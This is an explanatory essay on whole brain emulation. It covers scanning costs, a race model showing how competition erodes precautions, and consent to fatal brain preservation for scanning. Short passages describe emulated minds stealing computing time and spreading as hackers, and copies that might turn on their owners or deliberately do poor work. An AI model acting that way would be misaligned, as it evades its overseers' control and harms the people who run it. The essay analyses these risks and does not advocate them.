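# What a Race to Emulate the Human Brain Could Cut: Consent, Validation, Welfare and Fidelity

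## How a brain would be emulated, and which steps could be skipped

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Scientists would scan the brain finely enough to find its nerve cells and the connections between them, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model. A good enough model would have the memories of the original person or animal and behave much as the original would have. Science fiction calls this uploading. Nobody can do it for a human or a mouse, and the best models of a fruit fly's brain still leave out most of what a fly does.

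The usual starting point is *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford. Its closest successor is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the neuroscience by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). Both treat emulation as an engineering problem with stages. The order of the stages matters when considering what a rushed programme would skip, because carelessness in the early stages harms different people from carelessness in the late ones.

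### What counts as an emulation

A simulation of a brain reproduces some of its properties, while an emulation reproduces all the relevant ones. Sandberg and Bostrom also put the difference formally. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a brain at time *t*, *I* its inputs and *O* its outputs, with

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

The rule *f* updates the brain's state from one moment to the next, and *g* turns that state into behaviour. A model with its own rule *F* simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

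Real brains probably fail this strict test however good the engineering, because they are likely to contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise in the brain itself. A copy that met it would do something the original might have done, though not necessarily what the original would have done, so anyone testing a copy has to allow for some difference in behaviour.

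The internal rule matters because a system can imitate a person well without it. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

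How much of the brain's machinery an emulation must include is unsettled. The online summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a "minimal brain emulation" as one that covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of their connections, distinguishes cell types and runs at the timescale on which neurons fire. This definition doesn't require the model to learn. Max Schons, who led the project, sets a higher standard in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), adding hormones and similar chemical influences, as well as plasticity, the way connections change with experience. No existing model has everything on his list. A programme under pressure could build to the lower standard and still honestly call the result an emulation, which is one reason to ask what purposes a given copy is faithful enough to serve.

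### From living brain to running copy

Ideally the work begins while the subject is alive. Researchers record which neurons fire, how fast and in response to what, and use the recordings to set the model's parameters and later to check its output. In animals they can make active neurons glow, which usually takes genetic engineering and surgery. In people they have only electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe probes that surgeons inserted during brain operations. The probes recorded around 100 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at once, for ten to twenty minutes.

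Mapping the wiring requires a dead brain. Technicians use chemicals to preserve the tissue's structure, then remove the brain and cut it into sections, often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They then photograph every section with electron microscopes.

Scanning would destroy the brain because of the resolution it requires. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) explains that researchers need image elements a few tens of nanometres across to trace the finest nerve fibres and pick out synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. No instrument achieves that through a living skull. Functional MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the outer millimetre or so of a living mouse brain. X-rays pass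 through thicker pieces and might spare some of the cutting, but the most ambitious X-ray project, which aims to map an entire human brain, works at 300 nanometres and will not resolve synapses. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss non-destructive scanning and the gradual replacement of neurons.

A scan that destroys the brain also cannot be repeated. If researchers later discover that a protein they had not looked for mattered, they can measure it only in future brains.

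Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from section to section. This produces a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and human proofreaders correct the errors.

A connectome from electron microscopy lacks much of the information needed for a working model. The greyscale images show the shapes of neurons and where they touch, but very little about which chemical passes between them, which receptors bind it or which ion channels (the pores that let electric charge in and out of a cell) are in the membrane. Those details determine how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires. Expansion microscopy offers a way to get this information. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it to many times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes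 can see fine structure and fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins. They can now label about 20 proteins in one sample, but nobody has tried the method on anything close to the size of a human brain.

Until such data arrive, modellers fill the gaps with assumptions. Philip Shiu and colleagues did this in their 2024 model of the fruit fly brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe in their survey. Shiu is a co-author of the survey and holds equity in Eon Systems, a company that works on emulating the fly. His team took more than 127,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses from a connectome, used predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and fitted a single number for the strength of every synapse. Neurons in the model were silent unless stimulated. The model still predicted parts of the fly's feeding and grooming circuits, and experiments on real flies confirmed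 those predictions. That is impressive for one fitted number, and it is evidence that wiring carries a lot of the information. It is much weaker evidence about moods, learning or anything else that depends on the chemistry the model left out.

The model then needs a simulated body and environment. The 2008 roadmap has a chapter on each, and these cover sight, hearing, smell, taste and touch. Researchers can then run the model and test it by comparing its activity with recordings they held back during fitting, and its behaviour with the original's. If either doesn't match, they collect more data.

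Once an emulation works, it can be duplicated by copying a file, without repeating the scan, the tracing or the fitting. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact of such "copyable brains" could be immense. Running each copy would still take a lot of computing power, and Schons expects a human-scale model to need roughly as much as a large data centre provides.

### The size of the job

Schons reports an estimate from the medical charity Wellcome that photographing one mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain, at around 1,200 cubic centimetres, has some 2,400 times the volume, so at the same rate it would take about 240,000 microscope-years. If the mouse brain took four years, the human figure would be roughly 190,000. Zanichelli and colleagues give higher estimates of 40 to 50 microscopes over five years for a mouse and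 about 30,000 over a decade for a human, which is 300,000 microscope-years. On any of these estimates, a human scan is an industrial project, and finishing it in one year instead of ten would require ten times as many microscopes.

Proofreading is a bigger obstacle. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that proofreading one mouse connectome by hand would take around 100,000 person-years, and E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing a rival method, attributes more than 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome to this step. Experts who corrected a sample of human cortex spent over three and a half hours on each neuron. At that pace, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Schons credits a recent Google tool, PATHFINDER, with cutting manual proofreading about 80-fold, which would still leave nearly two million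 person-years. A human connectome therefore has to wait for software that people trust to correct its own errors.

The table gives the other quantities. The image sizes come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the memory and cost estimates come from Schons. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
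| Raw images at 10 nanometres | about 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Memory to run a simple model | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1 to 3 petabytes |
| First connectome | low hundreds of millions of dollars | about $100 billion |
| First convincing emulation | about $1 billion | tens of billions of dollars |

The last two human figures look inconsistent because the emulation seems to cost less than the connectome it depends on. The connectome figure assumes nearly automatic proofreading and today's prices for microscopes and storage. The emulation figure is for the late 2040s and presumably assumes that prices will have fallen by then. Schons says that his costs could easily be ten times too low. The project's three-page digest, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), gives rounder budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. These are order-of-magnitude guesses,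 but they are good enough to show that a human emulation would need a government, a very large company or a coalition behind it.

### Where the field stands

Researchers have complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for adult fruit flies, including the whole central nervous system of a male. In mice they have densely mapped one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and its first release included 104 fully proofread cells.

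Recording neural activity lags further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone has recorded more than 90% of the neurons individually and at the same time. The nearest attempts reach about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm. They think full coverage will never be possible in humans, so anyone emulating a human brain would have to infer how its neurons behave from how they look in dead tissue, a method nobody has yet shown to work, even in a fly.

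Computing power is the smallest obstacle. Schons estimates that a 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has, yet there is still no good emulation of a worm. In work published in 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on some 14,000 graphics processors. They guessed the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show a cell, so the model has almost none of any person's real wiring. They also gave each neuron perhaps a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses and ran the model at around a hundredth of natural speed. These cases support the survey's conclusion that a shortage of good experimental data is holding the field back.

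Mouse models sit between those extremes. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the example of a model of a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent of the animal's total. It expected full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly in three to eight years and of a human in a few decades. One of the survey's authors works at the institute, so its forecast is not independent. Schons gives the same range for the small animals, the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human, but says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that.

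A race to emulate the human brain is still hypothetical, since there is no known crash programme to do it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation of any kind, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts an international coalition for human emulation "about a decade or more" away. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic rather than copies of particular people, because researchers will have to pool data from many individuals to get enough. Copying a particular person, including their memories, is a further and more speculative step, and it raises most of the worries about consent and identity.

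### Where the shortcuts fall

A programme in a hurry could save more time at some stages than at others. Schons doubts that even very capable AI would speed up the whole sequence much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be handled. A fixative takes the same time to work however many microscopes a programme buys. The steps that protect someone are easier to drop, since the emulation will run without them.

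The technical literature barely covers most of these steps. Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop set ethics aside to concentrate on feasibility, and the 2025 survey does the same. Both do discuss validation, which means testing whether a model matches the brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. The 2008 roadmap gives it about a page, and Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard criteria for it.

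Failures of consent would happen at the start, before anyone chemically preserves the brain tissue. If scanning destroys the brain, a person who agreed under pressure or on false information cannot withdraw afterwards, and is harmed whether or not the copy ever works.

A programme can skip validation as early as the tracing, by accepting whatever wiring the software produces, but validation would mainly be skipped between the emulation's first run and its first use. If the copy is not much like the person who died to make it, that person loses out, and so does anyone who relies on the copy's judgement.

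The same test runs also create a risk of neglected suffering. Early emulations will have unintended flaws, and if a flawed emulation of an animal or a person can feel anything, each run might hurt it. More thorough validation requires more runs, so it could also cause more suffering.

Last, a developer might deploy an unfaithful copy, with parts missing or with values and mental health that have drifted from the original's, because it does the job well enough to sell. The defect would already be in the model's file, so every copy started from that file would have it too.

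## Why competitors would skip precautions

A developer could want to take all of these steps and still skip some for fear that a less careful rival would finish first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a short mathematical model to work out how that fear affects a race. The model is a way of reasoning about incentives and is not based on data. They developed it with artificial intelligence in mind, but they say it fits other technological races where finishing first brings a large advantage. The race to emulate the brain could be one of these, since a company could train one emulated worker and then copy the file a million times. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson (2012) thinks the earliest emulations might gain from moving first and fill many kinds of job.

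### The race model

Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precaution slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity", and it measures how much worse a team considers a rival's success than its own. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Even a well-meaning team would have a high *e* if it expected its rivals to misuse the technology.

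Now suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. The leader would like to take full precautions, since a disaster would cost it everything, but it has to stay in front. If it chooses a level *s*, the runner-up can do one of two things:

- It can stand back. The leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, so the runner-up expects *s*(1 − *e*).
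- It can overtake. To do so it must cut its own precautions to just below *s* − *D*, and it then expects a payoff of about *s* − *D*.

The runner-up benefits from overtaking if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The most precaution the leader can keep is therefore *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the same reason, which is that at that level the runner-up's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

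With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its precautions at 0.4 without being overtaken. The runner-up expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from standing back and the same from overtaking, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would expect 0.3 from standing back and 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of a disaster that neither team wants.

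Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. In their model, two teams with maximal enmity cause a disaster two-thirds of the time if they know each other's capabilities, and half the time if neither knows even its own. Halving the enmity lowers those figures to 42% and zero. With five teams at maximal enmity, they are 83% and 80%. Friendlier rivals help a great deal, and fewer teams usually help. More surprisingly, ignorance also helps, because a team that can't see a rival close behind has less reason to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

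Emulation teams would probably know a fair amount about each other, because the microscopes needed for a human scan would be hard to hide. Teams could more easily keep progress in neuroscience secret.

### When the harm falls on someone else

In this model, teams take precautions only because a disaster hurts the team that causes it. Many of the harms in emulation need not hurt the company responsible. If a person dies in a scan they never properly agreed to, or a copy suffers during testing, the company may still own a working emulation. The next step, which is not part of the paper, extends the model to harms of this kind.

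In this version of the model, only the payoffs change. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*, whatever precautions the winner took, and 1 − *s* is the probability that the subject comes to harm. The runner-up gains *e* by winning and loses nothing by being careless. If it cares at all who wins, it will cut its precautions to zero when it has to, making its score equal to its full capability. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own precautions below *D*. With a lead of 0.2, it can keep precautions of at most 0.2, half of what it could keep before. With no lead, it can keep none.

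A dead heat leaves nothing in the original model either. The two versions come apart when the rivals are on fairly good terms:

| Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Most precaution if a disaster hurts everyone | Most precaution if only the subject is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0 | any above 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column does not depend on enmity. Teams that get on well will cut subjects' protections as deeply as bitter enemies would, unless they get on so well that they stop competing. *D* is also only an upper limit. The leader has no selfish reason to use its lead to protect the subject, so it will do so only if it cares about that person or has to answer to somebody who does.

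Some precautions protect the product by checking that the copy can do the job, stays stable for longer than a week and won't turn on its owner. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, similarly argues that developers have a reason to be safe in at least some respects, because their systems must work in the real world. Other precautions protect the subject, meaning the original or the copy, such as getting real consent, limiting painful test runs, and checking that the copy has kept the person's memories and character as well as their skills. Competition weakens both kinds of precaution, but a winner that skips the second kind may lose nothing by it.

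Some precautions also serve a firm's commercial interests, and scanning only volunteers is one of them. Hanson remarks that an emulation will perhaps do a job for you if you give it enough reason to. A copy of someone who was tricked into being scanned might refuse, or do the work badly on purpose. Hanson also expects profit-seeking firms to scan the smartest and most conscientious people they can find, and such people are easier to recruit than to coerce. But this only gives firms a reason to want willing copies, and a copy can be willing even if the original person wasn't properly informed. Someone who was badly misled about the odds of success might wake up as a copy and be delighted that the scan worked.

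The extension probably exaggerates the danger to precautions that take little time. In the model, every unit of precaution slows a project by the same amount, but explaining a scan honestly to a volunteer takes days in a project that lasts years. A leader a few months ahead could spare those days. It would find it harder to spare the time for a long search for willing subjects, or for a year of extra checks on a copy that already works.

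The law could also give competitors a financial reason to protect their subjects, if courts made the winner pay heavily for harming one. This would deter companies more than a state running its own secret programme, and states have experimented on people in wartime.

### Openness and stolen computing time

Publishing everything might keep teams from using secrecy to hide the precautions they skip. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think that whether openness is the right remedy depends on computer security. They focus mainly on catastrophe and the balance of power between states, and less on the person being scanned.

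*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* treats emulation as comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, and destabilising if computing time is easy to steal. This is presumably because each copy needs hardware to run on. Anyone who wants a million copies has to pay for a million copies' worth of computing, which slows them down and makes them easier to notice. Theft removes that limit. An emulated hacker could spread onto other people's machines, and each new copy would be another hacker. A forum thread about the paper, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, highlights a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins".

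Whether openness helps or hurts depends on whether computers can be made secure. If they can, published methods are useful only to people who pay for the hardware. Many groups could then build emulations at about the same time, none would have much of a lead, and outsiders could check the software for mistakes. If computers can't be made secure, publication gives working tools to whoever is best at stealing the hardware. Poor security would also be terrible for the person emulated, because someone accountable to nobody could steal the file and run it on an unknown machine. Eckersley and Sandberg see some reason to think computers can be made secure, and they tentatively recommend open science and free software.

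In the race model, sharing every discovery pushes *D* towards zero, the most dangerous value, though it may also build trust and so lower *e*. For disasters that hurt everyone, the outcome depends on which of the two falls faster. For harms that fall only on the subject, *e* makes no difference, so openness that only evens up the race removes any room a conscientious leader had to take precautions. Openness would do more for subjects if it covered consent records and test logs as well as code, or if it led the teams to merge, a step Armstrong and colleagues also recommend.

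Eckersley and Sandberg also think it would broadly be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because processors would still be slower and its effects would be more gradual. That is sensible, but it also gives a well-meaning team a safety argument for hurrying, and the team would be most tempted to skip the precautions that protect the subject.

### Which obstacle falls last

The reward for being first depends partly on the order in which the technical problems are solved. Emulation won't work until scanning, neuroscience and computing are all ready. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of a book by Bostrom, compares this to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where better tools get you nothing until the door opens, and then you get everything inside. Because the engineers are copying an existing design, they could go from very little to a working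 mind without many useful products in between.

Computers keep improving while the other two problems delay emulation. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about joint work with Shulman, calls the surplus computing power a hardware overhang. The group that solves the last problem can run many copies at once, or very fast ones, on existing machines. Sandberg writes mostly about artificial intelligence but notes that the overhang applies to emulation too. He warns that a sudden late breakthrough would bring strong first-mover advantages and "incentives to compromise on safety".

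Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, roughly estimated how likely each of the three cases is. His program generated 100,000 possible futures, randomly choosing for each how detailed an emulation must be, what budget a project has, how quickly computers improve, and when scanning and neuroscience are ready. Computing was the last to be ready in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of historical data on computers, the shares became 32%, 51% and 17%. Percentages that change this much are unreliable, and Sandberg himself says the model mostly combines his own guesses, so his account of what follows from each ordering is more useful.

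If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers can already scan and model small animals while they wait for machines big enough to emulate a human, so everyone gets plenty of warning. The first human emulation is also expensive, at between $1 million and $1 billion in the model. At that price, the first team gains little besides prestige and rivals have time to catch up, so the race model's assumption of an enormous prize for the winner doesn't hold yet.

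If neuroscience is the last requirement for emulation to be met, the breakthrough can follow decades of apparent failure, when most governments have stopped paying attention. Computing may be cheap by then. In the most extreme quarter of the cases Sandberg describes, a million dollars buys several billion emulations, though he is unsure how seriously to take these cases. Many brains may also have been scanned already. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, less confidently than they make their other claims, that scanning brains before fully understanding them may be safer, because emulation would then start with a larger population. That might stop copies of a few people from dominating. But the people scanned would have consented, if at all, before anyone could tell them what running the scan would involve.

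If scanning is the last required technology to be ready, a few brains may be copied many times. Hanson imagines a society of trillions made up mostly of copies of a few hundred people, chosen from seven billion. Companies would compete hard to scan those people first.

Sandberg's 56% for computing now looks too high, because scanning and neuroscience look much further off than computing power. He had expected scanning to take about a decade once serious work began. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the remaining problem into scanning and "functionalization", or learning the rules by which neurons compute and how these change over time.

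People would notice a project as large as a human brain scan, so it would give some warning. But scanning is getting easier. Schons describes protein barcodes that make each neuron light up in a distinct colour, so that software can follow it more easily. If such methods succeed, neuroscience could well be the last problem left to solve, and emulation would arrive most suddenly in that case.

### Could emulation make rivals more careful?

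Salamon is more hopeful in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. It discusses the danger of a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match the full range of human abilities. She thinks that race would probably go better if emulation came first, partly because copies of people are relatively well understood, so more of the safety work can be done before the technology exists.

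Her other main argument is that fast emulations could give the leader much more time to work on safety. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a leader with a similar advantage had emulations running at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of subjective time to design careful safety measures. In the race model, this would be an enormous *D*, large enough to allow every kind of precaution.

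These arguments are good, but the most optimistic version of the case combines the long lead with early warnings from emulated animals, and the two need opposite conditions. The warnings come when computing is scarce and the first human emulation can barely run. A thousandfold speed-up needs plentiful computing, and emulation is then likely to arrive suddenly. If emulation arrives slowly, a fast race could still follow once computers improve, but the first team would by then have lost much of its head start.

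The 4,000 years begin only after someone has been scanned and the copy works, which is too late to improve the original's consent or prevent any harm that early test runs did to earlier versions. The leader also has to trust the copies before it can hand safety work to them, and checking whether they deserve that trust is one of the steps a race would shorten. We know what to expect from an emulation only if it is faithful to the original. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on catastrophic risk, raised the possibility of very capable emulations that aren't quite human. He asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. In a race, some competitor would be tempted to make that trade.

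Speed causes another problem once the rival has emulations too. Hanson says that a software race between groups of fast copies "would be over in an instant". Copies running at a thousand times human speed could do about 19 years of work during a one-week lead, while a court or an ethics committee would have only a week to work in.

Some of the safety measures Salamon has in mind would leave the copies worse off. She suggests that a developer could test someone carefully, restart them from the beginning, test them again and place them in tightly controlled roles. She illustrates this with a picture of a panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, calls it somewhat dystopian, and accepts that moral objections might rule it out. It might protect the product very well. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, describes how related emulations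 could become willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. He thinks such groups could help solve global coordination problems but could also override human values. Their members would be poorly placed to insist on their own protection.

Salamon is least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first, because better scanning, neuroscience and hardware would also speed up AI built on ideas from the brain.

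Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argue that states would gain more from controlling advanced AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find an agreement harder to verify. A bomb needs rare materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Emulation falls between the two. Until a scan is finished, the project needs a preserved human brain and halls full of microscopes, and inspectors can look for both. Afterwards the emulation is a file, and a test run looks much like any other program on a server. An agreement about who may be scanned, and on what terms, would therefore be easier to enforce than one about how to treat the copies. Inspectors could check for a signed consent form, though they would still have to find out what the person had been told before signing.

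## Consenting to a scan that kills

Whether a volunteer really consented depends partly on what the developer told them. The volunteer must also have been able to weigh the decision and free to refuse or back out. Emulation makes these conditions harder to meet, because the scan requires the volunteer's death and the way they die affects how good the scan can be.

### Why the timing of death matters

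Technicians preserve a whole brain by pumping chemicals through its blood vessels, which becomes difficult within minutes of the heart stopping. The cells last longer, but that helps little if the preservative can't reach them. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. Most thought the wiring of a promptly cooled brain would probably become untraceable between three hours and five days after cardiac arrest.

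A delay between death and preservation can damage the brain. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. She arranged an assisted suicide and asked a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, to preserve her brain. The police and the public prosecutor had to release her body first, and the autopsy took place 20 hours after she died. The doctors could still make out synapses in a sample, but holes had opened up throughout the tissue. In two similar cases the delay was over 24 hours, and the decay was visible to the naked eye.

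Nectome, an American company that sells brain preservation, has tried to start the process sooner after death. Its founder, Aurelia Song, preserved the brain of a 46-year-old man who had died of ALS and donated his body to research. Song writes in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026) that she started the pumps about 90 minutes after his death. She knows of no better-preserved whole human brain, but some regions received no preservative. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth reviewed images from a region that did, and thought its wiring could not be traced. After experiments on rats, Song now believes that preservation must start within twelve minutes of death. If she is right, a good scan requires a death planned in advance.

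### Fixing the brain

The technique behind these attempts is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy published in 2015 after testing it on rabbits and pigs. Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, describes how it might work in a hospital:

1. Doctors anaesthetise the patient. A surgeon opens the chest and connects the main blood vessels to a pump.
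2. The pump replaces the blood with an oxygenated solution, so that clots don't form.
3. Within a minute, glutaraldehyde follows. This chemical binds the proteins in each cell into a firm mesh and stops the cell's chemistry almost instantly. By any current standard, the patient is now dead.
4. After about half an hour, technicians begin adding a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, and raise its concentration to 65% over several hours.
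5. They cool the body to −130 °C. The antifreeze lets it harden like glass, without ice crystals.

Technicians fix the cells in place with glutaraldehyde before adding antifreeze. Antifreeze draws water out of brain tissue and crushes the neurons if it goes in too quickly, and fixing the cells first lets technicians add it slowly.

The method won both prizes offered by the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that Hayworth co-founded, for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. Hayworth watched Song work for three days and sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he left. He then imaged pieces from different parts of each brain, and he and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images. This is good evidence that the method preserves wiring in a laboratory animal. The judges didn't test whether anyone could recover a memory from the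 tissue. Seven years later, McKenzie and colleagues still knew of no method that had preserved a whole human brain to the same standard.

The Brain Preservation Foundation announced that the pig result cleared the way for a "last resort" medical option. Hayworth argues that terminal patients should be offered it, starting from the widely held view that long-term memories consist mainly of changes to synapses. The method preserves synapses and most of the proteins around them, so he reasons that it probably preserves the memories. He thinks doctors should refuse the option only if science rules out any possibility of revival. In his view, doctors may believe that a copy wouldn't be the same person, but they shouldn't impose that belief on a patient.

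That argument is persuasive against a ban, but it does less to show that a patient can give informed consent, since "possible" covers anything from a near certainty to one chance in a million. As a safeguard, Hayworth also proposes that an outside organisation scan the preserved brain, take needle samples and report any damage to the surgeons, the family and the regulator. These checks would catch a botched procedure, but only after the patient had died, so they would mostly protect later patients.

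### From deposits to pre-sales

In 2018 Nectome proposed something close to Hayworth's procedure. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome* (2018) describes the plan to connect terminally ill customers to life support, anaesthetise them and pump in the embalming chemicals while they were still alive. The company had taken deposits, including one from the investor Sam Altman, though the service was not yet on sale. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its contract with Nectome.

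Nectome's current offer keeps to existing law by waiting for legal death. In *Less Dead*, Song (2026) explains that a terminally ill client would travel to a centre in Oregon, where doctors can legally prescribe life-ending drugs to some dying patients. After the client swallowed the drugs and was declared dead, the surgeon would have twelve minutes to begin. Nectome would then store the whole body at −32 °C. The company has opened pre-sales, at $100,000 according to a commenter on the post, and in March 2026 it hoped to preserve its first clients that year. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that ethicists warn that combining assisted dying with a commercial service could strain the purpose of Oregon's law.

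There is less evidence for the new version than for the old one. Nectome has a preprint on pigs, in which the surgery took as little as four and a half minutes. It also demonstrated the method on a rat for Andrew Critch, co-founder of a philanthropic fund. Critch chose the tissue slices at random, had a university laboratory image them and consulted neuroscientists, who were satisfied. The fund then invested $550,000. Most start-ups invite less scrutiny than this, but none of the tests involved a human brain.

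Alcor, the Cryonics Institute and Tomorrow Biostasis also preserve people, using cryonics, which traditionally relies on cold and antifreeze without chemical fixation. The Erlangen hospital keeps fixed brains in an archive. Epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026) reports that several hundred people have been preserved worldwide and thousands more have signed up. These services all store the dead for an unspecified future, but they are the closest existing test of whether a person can consent to a destructive scan.

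### What a volunteer can be told

Nobody can give a volunteer reliable odds of revival. On average, the practitioners in McKenzie's study saw a 62% chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, and a 38% chance that today's methods would lose essential information even in ideal conditions. American doctors were less optimistic. In a survey that German and colleagues cite, their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that ideal preservation could keep enough information for a future recovery. Neither group has ever seen a revival, and although the practitioners know the techniques better, many of them make a living from the field.

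People can consent to a procedure whose odds are unknown. They join the first human trials of new drugs without knowing whether the drugs work, and their consent is valid if the researchers admit what they don't know. The Erlangen doctors did this well, telling their patient that the consequences of mapping her brain were "currently not foreseeable" and that restoring its function in the distant future was speculation. They also offered her ordinary brain donation or no donation at all, and recommended none of the three options.

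That statement was adequate for storing a brain in an archive, but someone about to be emulated would need to know much more, including whether the method has worked on an animal, how many attempts failed, what happened to the copies, and who will control the file. A developer could answer these questions, but its rivals would want the answers too. A company that keeps its failures secret for competitive reasons can't disclose them to every volunteer unless it trusts the volunteers to keep quiet.

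### Capacity, pressure and changing one's mind

Some diseases force a patient to choose between living longer and leaving a better brain to scan. Hayworth illustrates his proposal with a short story about a man who learns in 2030 that he has early Alzheimer's and sets a date for the procedure two years ahead, before the worst of the decline. If he waited longer, he would have more time with his family, but the disease would destroy more of the memories he hoped to save, and eventually he would be unable to consent. People with ALS can usually still make decisions at a late stage, so they can wait longer.

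Pressure can come from relatives, money troubles or a feeling that one ought to give something back. German and colleagues want an independent review, and they want patients to have had good palliative care and psychological support before deciding to die. To keep organ donation from becoming the reason for dying, they suggest that doctors approve the assisted death before anyone asks for consent to donate, and that separate teams handle the two.

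The same rule doesn't fit preservation well, because some patients would choose to die early only in the hope of a better-preserved brain. Reviewers could turn all these patients away, or they could accept the motive and examine whether it rests on realistic beliefs. The second approach respects patients more, but it requires reviewers who understand the neuroscience and don't work for the company.

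Nectome also complicates consent by letting a buyer assign the preservation to anyone, so the person paying may not be the person dying. A daughter might buy one for her father out of love, and he might go through with it earlier than he wanted because she had spent $100,000.

A client can back out at any time before swallowing the drugs. Under the 2018 plan, the last chance would have come just before the anaesthetic. Once fixation has begun, nobody can bring the patient back, but other people can still decide not to scan the preserved brain or not to run the scan. Consent could therefore cover each stage separately, with a named person allowed to stop the later ones. Nectome already asks for some of these instructions, including whether to cremate the client if the company is about to lose control of the body. Hayworth imagines contracts that allow historians to build an unconscious replica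 from someone's memories but forbid anyone to create a conscious emulation.
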